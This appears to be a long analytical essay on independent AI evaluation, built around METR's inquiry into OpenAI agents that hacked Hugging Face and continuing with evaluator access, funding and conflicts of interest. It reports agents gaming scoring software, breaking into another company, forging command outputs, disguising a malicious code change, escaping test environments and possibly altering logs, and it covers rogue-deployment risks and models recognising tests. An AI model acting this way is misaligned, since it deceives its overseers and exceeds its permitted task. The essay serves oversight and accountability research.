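METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists seven questions that the investigators and OpenAI agreed on. They covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, how they worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. The report also lists what the agreement left out, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, and whether OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

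The team expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because it kept finding that its evidence was incomplete.

The team started with about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and raw reasoning, and about 150,000 entries from the agents' message board. When the team asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million board entries, but the full set of entries arrived late on the last day. In its first draft, the team said it couldn't draw confident conclusions.

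On its second visit, in early August, the team tested how much evidence it was missing. It picked 100 messages at random and searched its transcripts, which OpenAI had selected, for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

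For the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the board, which found 1,196 transcripts and brought the total to about 1,300, after allowing for overlap. In a new sample of 100 messages, the team traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and nearly all the others to a particular agent. It concluded that it now had a little over 90% of what the agents had done on the board.

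The team learned only on this last visit that agents had forged parts of their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had faked the result of at least one command. The forgeries the team found were small experiments and easy to spot, but an earlier search for deception had missed them. If OpenAI hadn't invited the team back, readers of the report would probably have trusted the transcripts too much.

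### What the team established

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased model and the rest on Sol.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents with these tasks looked for ways to fool the scoring software. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked, not to steal the answers.

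The team could reach this conclusion because it had the agents' raw reasoning. Hugging Face's logs might show which files an agent opened, but not what it was looking for. The reasoning also showed that agents often recognised the attack as outside their task. Some expressed ethical doubts but rarely acted on them. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that had considered alerting a person, but none that did.

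The team also worked out how the agents organised themselves. One agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with that agent. The team needed the transcripts as well as the messages to find this out, because the messages show which orders were sent but not whether anyone followed them.

### Leaving the reading to AI

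Three people could not have read all 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes). If the average transcript had only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

The team therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts and pick out passages for people to read. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free. OpenAI also had to switch off Sol's hacking safeguards for the team because the safeguards had interfered with the analysis.

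The results were poor in several ways. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. The team ran 12 searches across the full set of transcripts but had no time to read or use much of the final analysis for three of them, including the one for evading security checks. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reports.

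Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had described the change so that it looked harmless. The Sol agent that wrote up the case did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second Sol agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

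This is a serious problem for an inquiry into Sol's own behaviour. The team found no sign that Sol had lied in its analysis, but wasn't confident it would have noticed a lie. A model from another company might have been a useful check, but OpenAI would have had to send its secret transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided that, though it might have been less capable.

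METR is right that it could not have carried out the inquiry in the time available without AI, but some of its findings deserve more trust than others. The team checked the completeness of its data by tracing messages, and OpenAI confirmed a sample of the times at which agents had acted, so those results are fairly solid. A finding that agents almost never tried to deceive people is weaker, because it depends on a model detecting deception in material that no person has read.

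### What the inquiry could not determine

The team could not run the unreleased model behind most of the attack. OpenAI told the team that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant that nobody could test what the model would have done if, for example, its instructions had explicitly ruled out attacks on other companies.

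The investigators also couldn't explain where the behaviour came from. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many of them followed orders from the message board. The investigators couldn't follow this up because training was outside the agreed scope of the inquiry.

The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. According to OpenAI, agents had been using similar message boards during training since May and kept breaking into its systems after 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from test environments. Axios drew on OpenAI's own 37-page report, which came out the same day as the outside team's 91-page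 report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's report in advance and could not vouch for it. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account to judge whether the company should have stopped the attack.

Agents may also have altered some of the evidence. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had enough control over the system that held it to change it fairly easily. METR thinks the agents probably didn't change anything important but can't rule it out.

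OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 passages, so the team had to paraphrase others. It also removed other information, including details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model. METR says that, apart from the gaps noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

Some readers blamed OpenAI for these limits. In the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash, by law if necessary. On 28 July, a day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR had described a much fuller inquiry that would cover training and the developer's planned fixes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR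 urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expected such an inquiry to take weeks or months and suggested that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

The six-day inquiry did this narrower job well. It gave the public an account of the agents' behaviour that was detailed and not written by OpenAI. It shouldn't count as an independent finding about OpenAI's own conduct, because the terms ruled that out.

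### METR's frontier risk report

Two months before the breach, METR published its Frontier Risk Report, which looked for danger without waiting for an incident. It examined whether AI agents inside frontier developers could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without people's knowledge or permission.

Besides access to their internal models, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast their AI was progressing. METR combined this with its own tests and published sources, and organised the evidence as a detective might:

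- **Means:** what harmful actions the agents were capable of.
- **Motive:** whether they might attempt them.
- **Opportunity:** whether the company's safeguards would let them succeed.

METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand a serious effort to shut it down. It expected that to change considerably within months.

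The evidence on opportunity was probably the weakest, because it relied most on the companies' descriptions of their own monitoring. Anthropic was a partial exception, since a METR employee had tested its monitoring directly.

The Hugging Face attack fits the report's warning fairly well. OpenAI had launched the agents, but it had not given them permission to organise hundreds of others or attack another company. Still, the report was a general warning about four companies, and OpenAI could not have learned from it which test environment to fix.

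The report also left out a good deal. Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR disclosed these changes only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could also have quit without public notice before it approved the use of its information. METR admits that it sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor central to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

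Readers therefore learned that the industry had a problem, but not which developer's was worst. That omission matters a lot to a customer choosing a model or a regulator deciding where to send inspectors. METR could justify it for a pilot, since four rival companies might not have joined if they had expected a ranking.

### What each level of access reveals

Casper, Kolt and colleagues set out much of the argument for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They argued that "black-box" access, which lets auditors only send a model prompts and read its answers, can reveal a fault but can't show that the model has none, because nobody can try every possible prompt. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of leading companies' private models had little more than this kind of access.

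The paper distinguishes several levels of access. The Hugging Face inquiry suggests that the table should also include interviews, which are not one of the paper's main levels.

| Access | What an investigator can do | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Set tasks and look for prompts that make the model fail | Why it fails, and faults that nobody thought to test for |
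| Some internal information (grey-box) | See, for example, how likely the model thought each possible next word was | Most of its inner workings |
| Full model internals (white-box) | Calculate attacks, study how the model represents ideas, and retrain it | How it came to be this way, and how the company uses it |
| Training and company records (outside-the-box) | Trace a fault to data, rewards or a decision; see what the company's own tests found | Anything that the company didn't record or that someone altered |
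| Staff interviews | Learn what the records mean and which ones to request | What staff don't know or won't say |

An investigator with full access to a model's internals can calculate, rather than guess, how small changes to a prompt would push the model towards a forbidden answer. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a person would be unlikely to think of them. Researchers have used this method on open models, and some of the prompts it produced also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

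The investigator can also retrain the model slightly, since a small number of harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training. If a model that refused every question about making a virus answers them well after an hour of retraining, it already had the knowledge, and a thief who stole the weights could extract it too.

A third use is to look for what a model represents internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor limited to queries could only collect conversations in which the model didn't do this. Examining the model's internals and finding no trace of whether the user was liberal or conservative would be much better evidence. They acknowledge that these methods are imperfect, and nobody had yet scaled a thorough analysis to large models.

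Companies have resisted going this far. The paper quotes Google's claim, made while lobbying the EU in 2021, that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than "direct access to source code". Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They accept that leaks are a real danger but point out that employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

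*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a stronger case for queries. It treats them as the minimum that any audit needs, because they give concrete evidence about the actual system, work on any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access. It does not settle when an auditor needs more than queries. It also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how a system would behave in practice, which is no longer safe to assume because models can now recognise a test.

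The Hugging Face inquiry is stronger evidence for giving investigators company records than for giving them access to model internals. The team had no access to the main model or its weights, but still learned a great deal from transcripts. Such records matter more now that models act as agents, because harm may come from a long series of actions instead of one bad answer. Interviews also helped, partly because the team learned from them how OpenAI had put the data together. The first embedded evaluators differ widely in which of these kinds of access they have, so their reports are hard to interpret unless they state what the evaluators could see.

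### The limits of the tests

Even with good access, an investigator can't assume that a model will behave in use as it did in a test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively. Giving a single model tools adds more things that can change the result, and having many agents work together adds still more.

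In a post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI reports a study comparing tests with real use. Models that often reasoned about how a test worked, which OpenAI calls "metagaming", obeyed warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. This surprised OpenAI, since the usual worry is that models behave better when they think someone is watching. But models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use.

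Tests may therefore be more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often one will misbehave. If one model ignores warnings in 2% of tests and another in 6%, a developer has some reason to prefer the first, but should not tell customers to expect a rate of 2%. The study comes from the company that made the models, so an outside group should try to repeat it.

A model may also behave differently depending on who seems to be asking. In August, Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while changing the user's identity. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer models no longer do, which makes the effect harder to detect. An embedded evaluator using a company account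 might therefore see slightly more cautious behaviour than the public does.

Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it hasn't detected that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of past use can't reveal a new problem before it happens. Both are right, which is a reason to use both methods. Samples of real use can show whether a known kind of misbehaviour is common, while tests can create dangerous situations that haven't come up yet.

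OpenAI tries to combine the two by replaying past work with a new model, as it did with Astra and the old Codex tasks. When a task involves tools, another model makes up the tools' responses. If these are inconsistent, the new model may still work out that the situation isn't real. OpenAI also has AI agents change a task repeatedly until the model being tested misbehaves. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data. Outsiders could use the same method if they had enough computing power and access to the company's tools.

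Tests still have some value. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research doubts that results apply much beyond the settings of a test, but he also told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. The Hugging Face inquiry is consistent with that, because the agents were mostly trying to pass the test they were taking, though some took risks to help others pass.

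The shortage of people may be harder to fix than the problems with the tests. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI, told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because nobody else can properly check the work done in that role. By that standard, neither three people at OpenAI in August nor six at Anthropic now could cover everything.

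### What more access would fix

More access would have solved several problems in the Hugging Face inquiry. If the team had been able to search OpenAI's records itself, it would not have spent its first two visits on a minority of the evidence. With training records, it could have checked whether OpenAI had rewarded agents for obeying one another. With a longer period to examine, it could have judged whether staff ignored the earlier warnings. OpenAI could also have kept a copy of the unreleased model on computers with no outside connection, so investigators could experiment on it safely. OpenAI made all of these decisions, and a contract or law could require a company to decide differently.

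Access would help only partly with models that recognise tests. Investigators who can read records of a model's ordinary work depend less on artificial tests, but that work may never include the rare situation that matters most. Studying the model's internals might reveal that it suspects a test even when it doesn't write this down, but the methods for reading internals are still unreliable.

More access would give investigators even more to read. The team's conclusions improved when OpenAI gave it four times as many transcripts, but it also had to rely on Sol to read them. More investigators and more time would help, though no realistic number of people could read everything. Investigators also need better ways to check AI analysis, such as planting known examples of deception among the transcripts and counting how many the AI finds. If it found 45 out of 50, they would have some idea of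 how much similar deception it was missing.

Even with access, investigators can't recover a record that an agent has forged or deleted. The developer has to prevent this by keeping logs where its agents can't reach them. An outside evaluator could test that protection before an incident by trying to alter the logs with an agent's permissions.

Findings about one model may not hold for the next. OpenAI accepts that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for its successor. A team that spent months studying the model behind the Hugging Face attack might understand it very well, but would still have to repeat much of the work on OpenAI's next model.

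## Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Even an evaluator with excellent access may hold back if the developer chooses and pays it. The developer can replace an evaluator that reports bad news, so one that wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. It can do this without lying, by skipping the experiment most likely to find trouble or by calling a failure "limited" when "serious" would be just as accurate.

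Suppose a developer pays $1 million for each test of its next four models. Even without any threat from the developer, a firm whose harsh report delays the first release might lose the other three contracts, worth $3 million, to a more lenient competitor. Over time, lenient firms would grow and strict ones would shrink, even if none of them changed how they worked. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

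### Pressure without a fee

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes less obvious pressures on evaluators. Evaluators often hire people from AI companies, who may still own shares they can't yet sell, so an accurate but damaging report could cost them money. Other staff may hope to work for the company later. An evaluator can also come to rely on one client for most of its income. Companies have discussed banning individual evaluators from working at two developers at once, and extending that ban to whole organisations would make such reliance more likely.

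An evaluator that refuses fees still needs access to models. METR lists only three of its risk assessments as having no company involvement, all on DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. It can't test an unreleased American model unless the developer agrees, so a developer can punish it by refusing access. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, has written that many researchers, including herself, have felt unable to share criticism of AI companies beyond a few trusted people. She attributed this mainly to confidentiality agreements and the companies' informal power.

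Companies also have power over researchers who have no contract with them, because they can suspend the researchers' accounts or accuse them of breaking the terms of service. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* announced an open letter asking companies to protect good-faith research from both. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) reserves the term "third-party" for these researchers and calls evaluators under contract "second-party", which includes every embedded evaluator at OpenAI and Anthropic.

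Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, is the standard cautionary example about paid auditors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees, and Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud. But we can't infer from a single scandal how common such behaviour is, or whether paying the auditor differently would have prevented it.

### The experiment in Gujarat

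An experiment with factories in western India provides much better evidence. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

The state of Gujarat required factories with a high potential for pollution to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the state's pollution regulator. The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 factories and randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, which ran for two years and had four main features:

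- The factory got an auditor at random instead of choosing one.
- The auditor received a flat fee, set above the going rate, from a central pool.
- Independent engineers went back to a random fifth of the auditors' readings and measured again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system produced nearly worthless reports. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit.

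Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Factory emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

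The researchers introduced most of the features together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Someone who copied only the central pool, without the repeat checks, might get nearly as good results, or might pay auditors for careless work that nobody notices.

### How far the result applies to AI

An AI evaluator that depends on the company it examines has the same incentive to please it. The Gujarat experiment shows that this incentive can corrupt a whole system of checks, even when a regulator receives the reports. But we can't infer from it how large the effect would be among AI evaluators, many of whom work for nonprofits and took the job because they worry about AI.

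The repeat checks are the hardest part to copy. An engineer can put a second instrument in the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, but AI has no agreed measurement of danger and no agreed limit. Some AI tests could still be repeated. For example, a second team could rerun the UK AI Security Institute's simulation with Astra and should count roughly as many malicious actions. But many of the most important findings are judgements. Two honest teams could look at the same records and disagree about whether a group of rogue agents could survive an attempt to shut it down, so disagreement wouldn't prove that either team was lenient.

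Random assignment is also harder with few evaluators. If only three organisations can test properly for scheming, a developer can guess which one will be assigned. A draw from the whole field might assign biologists to examine a hacking test, so an administrator would have to choose among groups with the right skills. That would still remove the main reason for leniency, because a harsh report wouldn't affect an evaluator's chance of getting the next job.

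Gujarat's factories also faced a regulator that could penalize them on the basis of honest reports, which gave them a reason to cut their emissions. Under the White House accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. Better-paid and better-chosen auditors might tell that committee the truth without making the company any safer.

### METR's money

METR has gone further than most evaluators to avoid financial dependence. It takes no payment for risk assessments and can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, which it advises on loss-of-control risks.

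Money is no longer METR's main constraint. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. CNBC reports that it received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. With that much funding, METR can turn down an assessment with bad terms and still pay its staff.

METR still depends on the companies for access to their models and free use of them, as it did in the Hugging Face inquiry. According to NPR, METR disclosed in one report that these benefits give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. METR deserves credit for disclosing the incentive, but disclosure doesn't remove it.

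Requiring developers to give outside evaluators free access could weaken this incentive. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice already calls for developers of the riskiest models to do this. Such a requirement would help most if someone other than the developer decided which evaluators got access.

Unpaid evaluators don't necessarily have full control over how their findings are presented, either. Tom's Guide reports that METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

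### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the two firms each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic said in the same announcement that direct payment isn't how funding should work in the long term. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government money but says the work is too urgent to wait. In the meantime, it plans to use different funding arrangements for different evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

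The fee is a smaller problem than the rest of Accenture's business with Anthropic. The two companies announced a joint business group in December 2025, nine months before the evaluation deal. According to Research Live's *Accenture and Anthropic expand partnership to grow businesses’ AI adoption*, about 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude, including engineers who would help install it at clients' businesses. Anthropic also described a joint product to help chief information officers put its coding tool, Claude Code, at the centre of their software development.

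Accenture therefore earns more when businesses trust Claude. If its evaluators found that Claude Code often hid its mistakes from users, publishing this would help the public but could lose sales for their colleagues. NPR found that neither Accenture's nor Anthropic's press release mentioned this conflict. Andersen had a similar conflict with Enron, although its consulting fees came from the company it audited, while much of Accenture's income from Claude presumably comes from other clients.

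Accenture has many other clients, so it could survive a dispute with Anthropic more easily than a small firm could. The agreement also leaves it free to evaluate other developers, and it knows how businesses use AI. These are good reasons to hire Accenture to find faults in Claude, but they don't make it a suitable judge of whether Anthropic keeps its safety promises, at least while the two companies sell Claude together.

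### The open letter and AEF-1

On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, a group of evaluators published an open letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". More than 100 AI researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* gives the letter's minimum conditions for an evaluating organisation:

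- No frontier AI company owns or governs it.
- It has no other significant commercial business with these companies.
- It accepts no payment or other reward that depends on what it finds.

Accenture appears to fail the second condition, while METR appears to meet all three. The conditions are sensible, but they wouldn't have prevented what happened in Gujarat. An auditor there could have met all three and still skewed its readings to keep a client, because the pressure came from the prospect of the next contract, not the terms of the current one. Under these conditions, a developer can still choose its evaluator, pay it a flat fee and replace it the following year.

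The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has a more detailed standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for an evaluation and includes a list of questions about how the work was done and what conflicts the evaluator had. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published how it applies each part:

- **Access and resources:** SecureBio asks for versions of a model both with and without safeguards, and says in its public report if it had too little access to judge a risk.
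- **Conflicts of interest:** It asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money for other work, but discloses the arrangement either way. It never accepts funding that depends on the results.
- **Control of the analysis:** It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions.
- **Methods and results:** It publishes enough about its tests, settings and access for readers to interpret the results.
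- **Sensitive information:** It removes dangerous biological details and trade secrets, but developers can't make it remove a result because the result is unfavourable.

SecureBio's work on Astra shows both the value of AEF-1 and its limits. Readers know how rushed the tests were because SecureBio disclosed it. But the standard didn't get SecureBio more time, so SecureBio narrowed its tests to fit. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the terms evaluators accept come down to "how much dignity they have". Evaluators could bargain harder if they all refused to work on such short notice, but the standard is voluntary, so a developer could give the work to whichever group agreed to a shorter test.

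### The charge about effective altruism

Some critics think the leading nonprofit evaluators are the wrong people for the job. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have singled out individuals at METR and other evaluators for close ties to the effective altruism movement and to the companies they would be checking. Members of the movement try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and many believe AI could cause human extinction.

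One accusation is that the evaluators are too friendly with AI companies, particularly Anthropic, to be strict with them. AFP reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

METR has some indirect financial ties and personal ties to AI companies. Its funding includes grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money largely for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and early investor in Anthropic. METR bars donations from employees of AI companies, but its policy doesn't mention investors. It has worked from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and it has disclosed that people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. An Anthropic employee recently left to join METR.

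One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who is now on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, which is a good answer to concerns about the August report. But the marriage would be a clear conflict of interest in any new assessment of OpenAI, and the simplest solution would be for the investigator to stay out of that work.

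AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well placed to judge what models can do. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed. METR has adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs a person's skills against the risk of bias. These are reasonable arguments for having some insiders on a team, but weaker arguments for having close friends assess each other's employers.

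The other accusation is that people who fear AI will exaggerate its dangers. METR's published work gives some reason to doubt this. Its Frontier Risk Report found, reassuringly, that a serious effort could still shut down a rogue deployment. When METR surveyed technical workers about how much AI had increased the value of their work, it warned that there were reasons to be sceptical of the size of the increases they reported. An organisation trying to exaggerate the dangers would probably have played down both the finding and the warning.

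A shared outlook could more easily affect which risks evaluators study. A group worried about extinction may spend millions looking for scheming and very little on other risks, such as chatbots that harm teenagers. The best answer is to add evaluators with other priorities, rather than exclude people for taking a danger seriously. Eric Syphard, who leads AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations leave out how often models create security flaws in the software they write. An evaluator from his industry might look for those flaws first, though a contractor with its own AI business would need the same checks for conflicts of interest.

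Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Rivals would have little reason to be lenient, but strong reason to exaggerate faults and copy what they saw.

### Philanthropy

Donations are the quickest way to end evaluators' reliance on company fees, and METR shows that donations can fund serious work. But this leaves developers paying nothing, which is hard to justify when they create the risks and can easily afford to pay.

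Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for the whole field. It can also make an evaluator dependent on a donor instead of a company. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and builds tests for models, received a general grant of $22.7 million from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists two other Coefficient grants that year, for a total of about $26 million. Epoch would have trouble replacing that money if Coefficient's priorities changed, though the grants don't show that Coefficient influences Epoch's findings.

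Evaluators should at least publish whether their large donors own shares in the companies they assess. METR's rule against donations from employees would be stronger if it also covered major investors.

### An industry levy

Developers could instead pay into a common fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at $10–50 million for each leading company, roughly what large American companies pay for a financial audit. Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years averages $200 million a year, at least four times as much, so the industry can afford it.

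The TÜVs, a group of German organisations that now inspect everything from cars to medical devices, are an encouraging precedent. The first began as an association that more than 20 business owners founded to inspect and insure steam boilers, after a boiler explosion killed someone at a German brewery in 1865. But those owners were protecting their own property and workers. An AI developer has less reason to pay for strict checks if most of the harm would fall on other people.

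A company that disliked the first reports could stop contributing to a voluntary fund. Legislation could make payment compulsory, as the law already does for the brokerage fees that support FINRA. Developers would also have to pool their money without breaking antitrust law, which is one reason Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund.

Most importantly, the fund in their plan would choose the assessors as well as pay them. If each developer picked its own assessor and the fund only paid, a strict assessor could still lose future work.

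### Assignment by a third party

A fund, a regulator or a standards body could assign evaluators to developers, as in Gujarat. Assignment addresses evaluators' incentive to be lenient more directly than changing who pays them.

If an independent body assigned evaluators, developers would lose some control over who enters their offices. They have legitimate reasons to screen for spies and conflicts of interest, and embedded evaluators need cooperation that a resentful company might not give. One compromise would be to let a developer reject one or two candidates, as long as it published its reasons. The body making the assignments would also need enough expertise to match evaluators to problems, and protection from industry pressure.

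One argument for the current system is that companies sometimes choose good evaluators. thezvi criticised the terms of OpenAI's November agreements but called the evaluators "four good picks". OpenAI had good reason to choose credible groups because the Hugging Face attack and Altman's promise were still fresh in people's minds. It may have less reason in a few years, when fewer people are paying attention.

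Licensing is a weaker alternative. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the nonprofit that helped draft the licensing provision in the FRONTIER Act, told CNBC that evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff" without government oversight. A licence would keep out the worst evaluators, but a developer could still pick the most lenient licensed one. Strict requirements could also worsen the shortage of evaluators. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements*, part of a US government report, warns that credentials could artificially limit their supply.

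### Public funding

Governments can employ evaluators themselves, as Britain does, or pay outside groups. Under either arrangement, evaluators no longer depend on the companies' money, and taxpayers have a good reason to pay because everyone benefits from the protection.

The main weakness of public funding is that a government that wants rapid growth in AI could cut the budget of an institute that keeps finding problems, or appoint a director less likely to look for them. Public-sector salaries also make it hard to hire specialists whom frontier developers want. Grants fixed for several years would help protect against political pressure, as would funding from more than one government, which METR already has from Britain and the EU.

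### Cooling-off periods and rotation

A cooling-off period is a fixed time, often a year, during which people may not move between an evaluator and a company it assesses. Restricting an evaluator's staff from joining the company after an assessment reduces the temptation to please a future employer, but California left this restriction out of its final law.

A waiting period is a substantial burden in a field with a few dozen organisations. A specialist might refuse to work for an evaluator if it meant a year without access to the best-paid jobs, unless the evaluator compensated them. A waiting period also does nothing about friendships, and little about shares that a former employee can't sell for several years. The evaluator would have to keep anyone who holds such shares off any assessment of that company.

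Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating assessors who work with a single company, as Britain requires for the auditors of listed companies. This would prevent long, comfortable relationships, but each new team would have to learn the company's systems from the beginning. Replacing only the people who lead an assessment, and keeping the same organisation, would preserve more of that knowledge, but the organisation could still become attached to its client.

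None of these remedies requires every developer to act at once. Anthropic, for example, could put part of its $1 billion into an independent fund now, commit the money for several years, and let the fund decide which evaluators to send.

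## What resident inspectors achieved in banking, nuclear power and aviation

People who want outside observers in AI companies often point to industries that already have inspectors. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, and Amodei would model an AI regulator on the aviation regulator. Critics point to failures in the same industries, and both sides have evidence. Closer supervision seems to have made American banks safer, but examiners at Silicon Valley Bank found many of its problems without getting them fixed before it collapsed.

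### How examiners work at a large bank

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, assigns a team of examiners to each of the largest financial firms. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes the teams at its New York branch. In 2014 each team had 8 to 21 members, 12 on average, plus about nine specialists in particular risks, such as bad loans or a shortage of cash. Some members follow the firm's finances, others study how it makes money, and others cover matters such as how it pays its staff. The head of the team deals directly with the chief executive and the board.

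The teams used to have offices inside the firms, which gave them easy access to senior managers and internal systems. By 2017 they had moved out, as technology made it easier to reach those systems from elsewhere. Their legal powers matter more than where they sit. The Federal Reserve can collect information from a bank's parent company, issue orders and act against "unsafe or unsound practices", even if the company hasn't broken a specific rule.

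In an examination, the team chooses a subject, tells the bank which documents and staff it wants to see, tests the bank's procedures and reports in writing. The Federal Reserve has several ways to increase the pressure if it finds a weakness:

1. A "Matter Requiring Attention" tells the bank to fix it.
2. A "Matter Requiring Immediate Attention" covers important or lingering weaknesses, which the bank must fix as a priority.
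3. If the bank doesn't fix the problem, examiners can lower its rating, which can prevent it from expanding.
4. The Federal Reserve can also take enforcement action, from an informal agreement called a memorandum of understanding to a formal order.

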